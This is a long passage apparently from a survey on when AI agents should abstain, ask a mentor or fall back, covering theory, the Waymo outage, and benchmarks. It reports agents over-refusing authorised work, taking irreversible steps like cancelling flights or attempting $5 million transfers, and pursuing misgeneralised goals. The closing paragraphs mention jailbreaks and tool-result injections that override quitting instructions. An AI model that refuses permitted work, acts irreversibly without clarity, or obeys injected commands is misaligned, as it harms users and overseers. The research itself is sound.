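Some researchers question whether penalties are necessary. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) train an agent to do well on average over many models that fit the data, rather than in the worst of them. In their simplest example, the data cover only one of two slot machines, and that machine pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic agent plays it forever, while their agent briefly tries the other machine and switches if it pays more.

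On 12 data sets of simulated running and hopping, their agent averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, on a scale where 100 is expert level. It did relatively well when the recorded behaviour was poor, but it was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 data sets with narrow coverage. On one hopping task, adding a penalty raised its score from 54 to 106. Even this method cuts off a simulated run when the models' predictions differ more than they ever did on the recorded data. All these scores come from simulators, where trying something unknown does no lasting damage.

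Unlike SeqRejectron, pessimistic planning also relies on the real environment working as it did during data collection. Its theorem offers no protection if the robot's motors lose torque or the floor becomes icy. HALT exists only in the agent's model, so if the robot reaches an unknown state, nothing stops it, and it takes whatever action its policy assigns there.

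## What the agent does instead: asking for help or using a safe fallback

An agent that recognises an unfamiliar state still has to act. It can ask a mentor for help or use a fallback such as stopping. Researchers have proved guarantees for both, but the proofs assume that the mentor answers immediately or that the fallback is harmless.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a robot has to press one of two unlabelled buttons on a new machine. One button gives it a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other burns out its motor, leaving it with a reward of 0 forever. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The robot can't learn by trial and error because its first press determines all its later rewards. Whatever rule it uses to choose, there is a way to assign the buttons that gives it at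 least a 50% chance of burning out its motor.

Most learning theory does not account for mistakes that the agent can't undo. Some theorems assume that the agent is reset to its starting state at regular intervals, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. Others, such as the one for R-max, don't count damage that the agent has already done. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that starts from the same state, with each running separately for *T* steps. If the mentor presses the right button and the agent presses the wrong one, the agent's regret is *T* − 1.

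### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, first studied a simpler problem in which the agent only has to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. In each round, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what they would do in the current state.

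A low average risk is not enough, because an agent with a risk of 1 in 1,000 per round has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. The total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, should therefore approach zero as the number of rounds grows, and so should the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help.

In general, no agent can achieve both. The proof divides a line of states into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has a small risk, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in the next. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections never get a question, and the agent can only guess in those. It guesses wrongly about 450,000 times, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of getting through every round safely is about 1 in 75,000. A mentor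 who knows the safe actions is certain to get through safely.

#### The algorithm

The agent needs some way to apply one answer to other states. Plaut and his co-authors assume *local generalization*: if the mentor's action in one state is safe, it is probably also safe in a similar state. Formally, let μ(*s*, *a*) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action *a* in state *s*, and let π(*s*) be the mentor's action there. Then for any two states *s* and *s*′,

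|μ(*s*, π(*s*)) − μ(*s*, π(*s*′))| ≤ *L*‖*s* − *s*′‖,

where *L* is a constant and ‖*s* − *s*′‖ is the distance between the states. With *L* = 1, borrowing the mentor's action from a state 0.01 away adds at most one percentage point of risk.

The 2025 version of the algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a check for unfamiliar states:

1. The learner proposes an action by drawing from a weighted list of candidate policies.
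2. The agent finds the nearest stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If that state is more than ε away, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the new state.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.
5. In a random share of rounds, it also asks the mentor in order to update the weights, and policies that disagree with the answer lose weight.

The second step compares the current state only with states in which the mentor took the proposed action. If a robot proposes to push a cup, a nearby state in which the mentor left a cup alone doesn't make pushing familiar.

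The random questions limit how often the learner proposes a wrong action, and the distance check limits how much each wrong proposal adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose two numbers describe each state, *L* = 1, and there are a million rounds. Under the theorem, ε is 0.01 and the learner asks about 100,000 random questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner then makes about 10 wrong proposals, and each adds at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of 0.1. Including the logarithm raises the total above 1, so the bound doesn't rule out that catastrophe is certain, and it becomes informative only over longer runs.

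Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that must also earn reward and whose actions determine their next state. They prove that regret in reward is at most *T* + 1 times the total extra risk in the simpler problem. Roughly, if the agent's errors have a 0.1 percent chance in total of taking it somewhere worse than the mentor would have gone, its expected reward falls by only about 0.1 percent of *T*, even if it loses every later reward when that happens. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only problems with a finite number of states, where an agent can eventually ask about every one.

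#### What the guarantee needs

When *n* numbers describe a state, both the regret and the number of questions grow as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), ignoring other factors. The power is less than 1, so regret per step and questions per step both approach zero, but very slowly. With *n* = 10 and a million steps, the formula gives about 530,000 questions, or more than one for every two steps. Cutting the rate of questions tenfold would take 10²² times as many steps. The agent starts with no data in this model, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of demonstrations could improve the bounds considerably.

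The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and so is a finite VC dimension if the states are *smooth*, meaning that the probability of any set of states is never more than a fixed multiple of its probability under some baseline distribution. The coffee robot's threshold for when to stop pouring has a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension, so the states need to be smooth. They are not smooth if a new machine fills every cup to exactly 70.3 percent. The same problem arises in any continuous environment where an action has one exact result, because the next state is then a single point.

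Finally, the agent must measure distances between states perfectly. If the robot describes objects only by weight, a 250-gram glass vase is very close to a 300-gram sponge that the mentor pushed aside, so the robot treats pushing the vase as familiar and does not ask. If the description includes the material, the vase can be far from the sponge, and the robot asks. The agent needs only the distance to the nearest stored state, not the description itself, but Plaut and colleagues compare knowing that distance perfectly to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which nobody has. The designer still has to anticipate that glass matters, as with a hypothesis class.

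Another reason the algorithm isn't practical yet is that its list of candidate policies has to approximate the whole class closely. For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million steps, the standard bound on the list's length is about 10⁷⁶.

### Pessimism about events without precedent

An agent can also decide when to ask without measuring distances. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At each step, it works as follows:

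1. It ranks the world-models by probability and keeps the top ones until they cover a share β of the total, such as 95 percent.
2. It values each policy by its expected reward in the worst of these models, and finds the policy with the highest such value.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world.
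4. If the mentor's value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise, it follows its own policy.

With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability of deferring approaches zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Suppose nobody has yet broken a vase. One possible world is exactly like the true one, except that all rewards are zero forever once a vase breaks. The agent's observations so far are equally likely in both worlds, so the ratio of the two worlds' probabilities stays the same. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the bad world among its top models. Any policy that breaks a vase then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another policy or defers to the mentor.

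If the bad world has a prior probability of *w*, the agent never causes the event for the first time, over its whole lifetime, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β)/*w*.

The designers don't have to list vases or define harm, as long as the set of world-models includes this bad world. But they must choose β without knowing *w*. If *w* is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires β = 0.99999999, and the agent must then plan for the worst of an enormous number of worlds.

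The guarantee doesn't cover events that the mentor causes, and it no longer applies to an event once it has happened. If the mentor knocks over a vase and rewards continue, the data rule out the bad world, and the theorem stops covering that event. The agent can also behave differently from the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½. The agent ends up choosing the better action more than half the time, however high β is.

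The agent's models must include the true world, which is the realizability assumption again. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every world a computer program can simulate, but then nobody can compute the agent's beliefs. Their results on reward and deferral also hold only in the limit, so they don't bound how long the agent might depend on its mentor, whereas Plaut and colleagues give a rate.

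### Caution without a mentor

Without a mentor, the Heaven or Hell problem returns unless another assumption takes the mentor's place. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume a fallback that is always safe. Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar states. In each round, it sees an input and either commits (follows that policy) or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0. Committing gives a reward of at most 1 but possibly far below 0, and the agent observes this reward, with some noise, only if it commits.

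An input's unfamiliarity is its distance from a central point where committing is known to be beneficial. The reward for committing is *Lipschitz*, meaning that it differs by at most *Lr* between two inputs a distance *r* apart. The reward can therefore become very bad far from the centre, but it can't drop suddenly. The inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

#### Two impossibility results

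An agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret. This happens if very distant inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite and the reward falls steadily with distance.

Being cautious does not always help either. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at distance 1,000 and *L* = 1. The reward for committing might be 1 every time or −999 every time. The agent can find out which only by committing once and risking a loss of 999. If it never commits, it may miss out on a total reward of 1,000. In general, the worst-case regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds whatever the agent does.

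#### The trusted region

Liaw and Plaut give an algorithm for inputs that are not all so far away:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln *T* around the central point. This is the trusted region.
2. Divide it into small cubes with sides of length *T*^(−1/(*n*+2)), where *n* is the number of dimensions.
3. Abstain on every input outside the region.
4. Inside it, commit unless the rewards seen so far in the same cube show, with high confidence, that committing there is harmful.

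The agent therefore experiments inside the trusted region and accepts losses there. For a million rounds, the radius is about 13.8, so with *L* = 1 a single error can cause a loss of about 14. The radius depends on how long the agent will run, not on what it has learned, because a longer run gives it more time to make up for a loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is unconditionally irreparable, since every loss becomes small compared with a long enough run, an assumption that fits a series of financial losses better than a death.

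Up to a constant factor, the expected regret is at most

(*L* + σ²) *T*^((*n*+1)/(*n*+2)) (ln *T*)^(*n*+1) + *T* · Pr(distance ≥ ln *T*),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region. With *n* = 10, its main factor is *T*^(11/12), so cutting average regret tenfold takes about 10¹² times as many rounds, even if we ignore the logarithm.

An agent that always abstained, however, would have a regret of at most 1 per round. Because of the logarithm, the first term falls below 1 per round only when *T* exceeds about 10³⁹⁰, for *n* = 10 with *L* + σ² = 1 and the constant ignored. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats always abstaining at any realistic scale.

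The second term is the reward the agent may give up by refusing distant inputs. If the share of inputs beyond distance *r* is 1/*r*, the agent refuses about 7 percent of inputs when *T* is a million and still about 3.6 percent when *T* is a trillion.

The assumption that inputs are independent is a serious restriction for an agent. In this model, nothing the agent does affects what it sees next, so it can't drive into a dead end or drop a tool it will need later. Plaut and his co-authors allow for both in their work on agents that can ask a mentor for help.

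### When stopping is dangerous

Setting the value of abstaining to exactly 0 mathematically expresses the fourth premise, that abstaining is safe. Suppose a self-driving car is in fast traffic. Driving on has an expected reward of −1 because the road markings are confusing, and stopping in the lane has an expected reward of −5 because of the cars behind. An agent that values stopping at 0 will stop, and its expected reward will be 4 lower than if it had driven on.

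If the designer knows how bad stopping is in every state, the agent can learn the difference in reward between committing and stopping, instead of just the reward for committing. The proof still works if that difference meets the same conditions. One condition is that committing is never better than stopping by more than a fixed amount, which fails if stopping can be arbitrarily bad. If the designer doesn't know how bad stopping is, the agent has to learn it by stopping, which brings back the original problem for the fallback.

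Some tasks have safe stopping points only at the beginning and the end. A surgical robot that stops after cutting an artery and before closing it has taken one of the worst actions available. A software agent that moves customer records may delete the old copies before it has finished writing the new ones. Each agent would have to decide whether it can finish before it starts the dangerous part. Handing over control halfway may not help, as the late handovers in Space Invaders showed.

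#### The San Francisco power outage

Driverless cars provided one case on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30 percent of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the outage.

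Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), gives a cause that closely matches the theory of asking for help. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed, a check Waymo introduced out of caution early in its deployment. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but the outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

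City officials later cited company data showing that Waymo's robotaxis made nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes during the December power outage in San Francisco (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), said that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote help when they are unsure what to do. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called the event an "operational management failure".

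In the mentor theorems, the answer arrives before the agent has to act, so waiting does no harm. During the San Francisco outage, waiting could do harm because some robotaxis were standing in the path of a fire engine. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car has not reached a safe resting state if it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. He notes that some stalled robotaxis blocked others, so the order in which they received help mattered. He adds that the cars could not have received remote help if the outage had cut off wireless communication.

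None of this shows that the cars should have driven on without asking. A wrong guess at a dark intersection can kill someone, and nobody has published an estimate of how many crashes the checks prevented. But Waymo eventually used a better fallback than stopping. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Pulling over is harder than stopping, though, and an unsure car may not be confident enough about its surroundings to do it.

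Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That information helps with only one kind of unfamiliar situation. In November 2026, the company paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis could not navigate flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

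### The load on supervisors

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each makes 1,000 decisions a day. If they abstain on 1 percent of decisions, they send 10,000 requests for help a day. At one minute per request, 21 people working eight-hour days can answer them all. Now suppose a change that affects every agent, such as a power outage or a software update on a website they all use, raises the abstention rate to 50 percent for a day. The agents send 500,000 requests, and answering them that day would take 1,042 people. The original 21 would need about 50 days.

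The theorems don't rule out overloading the supervisors. They limit the expected number of questions one agent asks over a long run, but those questions can all come in the same hour, and other agents may be asking at the same time. An average abstention rate measured on ordinary days is therefore a poor guide to how many supervisors a company needs. An attacker who can make agents abstain can also cause an overload deliberately.

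In practice, each supervisor already covers many agents. As of 17 February 2026, Waymo (2026) had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If 1,500 cars asked for help at once and each request took two minutes, the last car would wait about 43 minutes, even if all 70 assistants did nothing else. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the assistants give advice but don't drive the cars, and Senator Ed Markey has asked the US road safety regulator to investigate how the industry uses such workers.

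Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create spiralling delays, which can make matters worse than the shortage alone would. Overworked supervisors may also give worse answers. This wouldn't count as a failure under the mentor theorems, because they measure the agent against the mentor, and an agent that faithfully follows a hurried mentor's bad advice has no regret.

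Agents could reduce the mentor's load by sharing answers. If all 1,000 agents used one store of the mentor's past decisions, a single answer about a dark traffic light could make similar intersections familiar to all of them. This works only if the first answer arrives before the other agents ask. A wrong answer would also spread to every agent.

Plaut accepts that asking for help may become unworkable when there are too many agents per supervisor. He argues that, at least in high-stakes applications, developers should not deploy agents they cannot even partially supervise. He acknowledges that commercial pressure may lead companies to deploy them anyway, which is one reason he studies caution without a mentor.

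That pressure could be strong, because by the numbers above, a company that hired enough people for the 50 percent day would have work for only 2 percent of them on an ordinary day. Partial supervision is also a weak standard, since Waymo's cars had it during the outage. A stricter standard would require the fallback to stay safe for as long as the longest wait for help, with every agent using it at once. Warehouse robots that can put down their loads and stand still might meet that standard. Cars that stop in traffic lanes would not, and a company that could not make them pull over reliably would have to run fewer of them.

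## How well trained neural networks recognise when to refuse

A mentor or a fallback helps only if the agent recognises when to use it. Under the disagreement rule, the agent decides this by checking every hypothesis that fits the training data. Nobody can list those hypotheses for a large neural network, so engineers use substitutes. None of these substitutes meets all the conditions that the theorems require.

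The substitute that needs the least computation is the network's own confidence score, which is the largest of its outputs after they are scaled to add up to one. The system abstains when this score is too low. This method uses only one hypothesis, the trained network, and leaves out all the others that fit the data equally well. The score is also not the true probability that Chow's rule requires. A certified threshold can correct for that, but only for inputs like those in the test sample.

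An ensemble, such as the four networks in MOReL, provides several hypotheses, and the system abstains where they disagree. The proof that a unanimous answer is correct assumes that one of the hypotheses is the true rule, but a handful of networks from an enormous version space probably don't include it.

Other methods measure how far an input lies from the training data. Deep SVDD, for example, trains a network to map ordinary inputs into a small sphere and flags any input that lands far from the sphere's centre. The mentor theorems use a similar check but assume perfect distances, which a learned sphere doesn't provide.

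A developer can ask a language model whether it is sure, or tell it to stop when it isn't. This procedure uses neither a version space nor a measured distance, so none of the theorems applies to it. It also relies on the model following the instruction, which the theorems assume.

### The moved coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, jumps over gaps, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents ran past it to the end of the level. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Getting the coin and reaching the right-hand wall earn the same reward in every training level, so the training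 data doesn't determine which goal is correct.

Abstention is meant for cases that nobody foresaw. A designer who foresees the problem can easily fix it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20 percent of training levels was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Czempin, Trinh and colleagues (2026), whose results Plaut summarises, tested whether an agent could recognise the changed levels and ask for help. At each step, the agent either followed its trained policy or handed over to a mentor, which played the rest of the level. The researchers varied how readily each detection method triggered a request for help, and plotted the average return against the rate of requests. The baseline agent decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. If it hands over 30 percent of levels, it closes about 30 percent of the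 gap in average return between the trained agent and the mentor. A detection method is useful only if it achieves a higher return than this baseline at the same rate of requests.

The ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat this baseline. The two best methods were much simpler. In one, the agent asked for help when its largest action probability was low. In the other, it asked with a small fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen. The second method works because an agent that misses the coin stays in the level longer. With a 0.5 percent chance per step, it will have asked in 39 percent of levels that last 100 steps and in 92 percent of those that last 500. Plaut points out that this succeeds only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. He suggests a variant in which reaching the wrong goal kills the agent, and he calls all the methods moderately successful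 at best.

#### Why the detectors missed it

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, examined when agents asked for help. Agents that relied on output probabilities mostly asked at the far wall, after they had passed the coin. They rarely asked when they met the coin, although its position was the only important change. Deep SVDD did only slightly better when it used the raw image, in which the coin takes up very few pixels. When it used the agent's internal features, it did about as well as random asking, and its requests showed no connection with the coin's appearance.

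To see what a better method could achieve, Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on the changed levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. The first took the screen as input and requested help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was present and in none when it was absent. The second took only the agent's internal features as input and requested help in 6.1 percent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 percent without it. It had learned to request help near ledges, where the coin often was.

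The likely explanation is that the agent's features don't represent the coin, since the agent could earn every reward in training without noticing it. If so, a detector built on those features can't distinguish situations that differ only in the coin. The second helper's behaviour doesn't prove that the information is missing, since it may just have been hard to extract. Either way, a detector that relies on the agent's features can't easily use it.

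#### Other environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking the expert for help at random, at a rate tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and methods based on output probabilities beat Deep SVDD in ten.

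Danesh and colleagues set the threshold without access to the test environment, by rehearsing with a half-trained agent in the agent's role and the fully trained one as mentor. Choosing it with full knowledge of the test environment helped little in most cases, so the choice of threshold was not the main difficulty. A neural network that learned when to ask by trial and error in the test environment did substantially better in 10 of the 19 cases. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is too simple a rule. However, the learned rule was both more complex and trained on the test tasks, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

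Unlabelled data from the new environment can make the problem easier, as it does in PQ learning. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continued learning in levels with the moved coin but received no rewards there. It got the coin in 71.7 percent of new levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline that moved right and jumped at random. Validators in the SeqRejectron experiments also worked better when trained on unlabelled test runs. Most of the detectors that failed on CoinRun could learn only from the training levels.

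### Confidence in language models

A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter it picks can serve as a confidence score. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) used five sets of such questions to test 14 models fine-tuned for chat.

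A model's confidence scores are *calibrated* if, for example, answers with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. Most of the models tested were overconfident, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. However, the models' ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones rose strongly with accuracy. For GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 86 percent of the time. For Falcon 7B, the least accurate, the figure was 52 percent, barely better than chance.

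The final version of the study covered 15 models and reached the same conclusions. Plaut contrasts chat models with base models, which have not been trained for conversation. Base models are well calibrated, and their scores also predict correctness. He concludes that conversational training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it.

For abstention, how a model's confidence scores rank its answers matters more than the scores' exact values, provided that labelled examples are available to set the threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2 and an abstention earns 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above two thirds. If a model's confidence is 90 percent but it is right only 60 percent of the time, it would answer and lose an average of 0.2 points per question. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh instead used 20 labelled questions to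 choose each model's threshold, which substantially improved its score.

Later work suggests caution about asking a model to assess itself. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that models are significantly more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The chat format, which marks who wrote what, contributes to this "ownership bias".

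A model's confidence can be estimated from its internal state instead of by asking it. *Knowing When to Quit* describes a small "confidence meter" that estimates, at each step of a model's reasoning, the chance that it will end in a correct answer. The model stops if the estimate falls too low. On the hardest mathematics problems, this nearly doubled accuracy among the answers the model still gave. The proof that the stopping rule is optimal relies on idealised assumptions.

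Multiple-choice tests also don't measure whether a model notices that a question has no answer, perhaps because it rests on a false premise. The probabilities in these tests only compare the options on offer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers 35,000 unanswerable questions. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this benchmark showed that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning solves the problem. So models can improve at ranking their answers and still be no better at noticing when they shouldn't answer.

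### Telling agents that they may quit

When a language model agent fails to abstain, it may send an email, move money or delete files by mistake. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, tested whether a few added instructions would make agents stop in risky situations. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The user means no harm but leaves out important details. In one example, the user asks the agent to give "Alice Smith" delivery access without making clear which person to let in.

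Each of 12 models attempted the tasks under three prompts. The first did not mention quitting, and the second mentioned that the agent could quit. The third required it to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. A separate language model scored the results for safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3.

The second prompt raised safety by 0.17 on average. The third raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03, as Plaut reports. The averages hide large differences between models:

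| Model | Safety, original prompt | Safety, detailed quitting prompt | Tasks quit | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.02 | 2.23 | 72% | −0.01 |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 1.87 | 58% | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 | 2.13 | 12% | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.43 | 1% | +0.03 |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit almost three quarters of the tasks and lost hardly any helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. This is plausible because the original helpfulness scores were mostly around 1 out of 3. But every ToolEmu task is designed to be risky, so the small loss of helpfulness doesn't show how often the same prompt would make an agent wrongly quit an ordinary, clearly specified task.

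The study also didn't test a prompt that asks the agent to be careful but doesn't mention quitting, so some or all of the benefit may come from the reminder about safety. Plaut acknowledges this and plans to add such a prompt.

### Acting and abstaining on matched tasks

AgentAbstain, a benchmark by Liu and colleagues, tests both whether agents act when they should refuse and whether they refuse when they should act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes the second unsafe or impossible to carry out properly. An agent passes a pair only if it acts on the first task and refuses or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that decides at random can't score above 25 percent on average.

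Of the eight kinds of change, five are detectable from the start: a missing detail, an ambiguous request, contradictory requirements, unusually high stakes, and a lack of suitable tools. The other three appear only as the agent works: a tool failure, a conflict between two sources, and a new risk.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, all released by May 2026, so the results don't cover later ones. On average, the models passed 80.6 percent of the tasks where they should act and abstained properly on 59.1 percent of those where they should abstain. The 19 percent failure rate on the first kind of task is only an upper limit on false abstentions, because it includes attempts that failed.

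| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Models that were good at the tasks were not necessarily good at abstaining. Within a given model, success on one task of a pair was, if anything, slightly associated with failure on the other. Between model generations, the Claude and Gemini models improved at abstaining by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. Abstention therefore seems to depend more on what developers train for than on general ability.

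Agents passed 67 percent of pairs when they lacked a suitable tool, their best result, and 28 percent when the evidence conflicted, their worst. They were no more careful when a task would change something, such as a booking, than when it only required a report. In 74 percent of the failures where the problem emerged during the work, the agent had already received the relevant information from a tool and went ahead anyway. An alarm for unfamiliar inputs might therefore not have helped in these cases.

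The order of actions caused some of the worst failures. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook, seven models cancelled the flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account held too little money. Luo, Wen and Wang also treat timing as part of abstaining well in *Agentic Abstention*. They distinguish agents that stop as soon as a task is clearly impossible from those that stop only after further useless steps, or never.

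### Checks outside the model

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, argue that current incentives teach agents to proceed. On a test that rewards only completed tasks, an agent with a 30 percent chance of guessing a missing detail correctly has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and may score zero if it stops to ask. They note that some tests of web agents give a score of zero both for refusing and for leaking someone's credit card details.

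Their alternative, *informed abstention*, is a pause with a stated reason and a next step. A program outside the model intercepts each action before it takes effect:

1. It checks that the request contains every detail the tool requires.
2. It checks that the current state of the system is what the agent assumes, with a limited number of retries.
3. It asks a separate language model whether the user has authorised the action.

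If a check fails, the agent asks for the missing detail, verifies the uncertain fact or hands over to a person.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this with seven models on 120 hazardous and 24 safe requests from personnel work and computer system management. Each cell below gives the share of hazardous requests blocked, followed by the share of safe requests completed.

| Model | No instructions | Safety prompt only | Outside checks |
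|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

With a safety prompt, GPT-4o completed just one of the 24 safe requests, even though the user had explicitly authorised them all. The quitting experiment couldn't measure this kind of disruption. The quitting prompt is different, so it might not be as disruptive, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed more safe requests with the safety prompt than without it. But developers can't assume that an instruction to be cautious will cause little disruption without testing it on ordinary tasks.

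The outside checks did better on both measures for most models, though about one hazardous request in ten still got through. People must also specify, for every tool, which details it needs and which actions require approval. This is practical for a fixed set of payroll tools but much harder for an agent with hundreds of tools. The checks cover only what their designers thought to include, as with a hypothesis class.

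### Inputs crafted to look familiar

An attacker can alter an input so that a network gives the wrong answer with high confidence. For images, the change may be too small for a person to see. Florian Tramèr showed in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that detecting such inputs in order to abstain isn't much easier than classifying them correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out the right answer.

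Suppose a system always answers ordinary images correctly. If an attacker changes an image by up to a distance ε, the system either still answers correctly or refuses. Anyone could then build a classifier that never refuses and withstands changes of up to ε/2:

1. Take the image, which an attacker may have changed by up to ε/2.
2. Search all images within ε/2 of it for one that the system accepts.
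3. Give the system's answer for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original image is within range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the answer is correct. For example, a detector that handles changes of 8 brightness levels per pixel implies a classifier that handles changes of 4.

The search would take far too long to be a practical way to build a classifier. But it needs no extra training data, and it shows that a reliable detector already contains the information for a robust classifier, which researchers have found very hard to produce. Tramèr applied this argument to published detectors and found that the claims for most of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best known classifiers, which is a strong reason to doubt those claims.

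Conversely, if a classifier withstands changes of up to ε/2, a system can use it to withstand changes of up to ε by refusing whenever some image within ε/2 of the input would get a different answer. Abstention therefore roughly doubles the size of the attack a system can handle, but it doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. The argument applies to a detector fixed in advance, whereas Rejectron adapts to a whole batch of inputs.

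Text has no equally natural measure of distance, because an attacker can reword a request completely. Plaut treats jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, as an adversarial form of distribution shift. Refusal training protects a model only if it generalises to these prompts. Instructions to quit or ask for help are vulnerable in the same way. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite attacks that override them with role play, false claims of authority or commands hidden in a tool's results.

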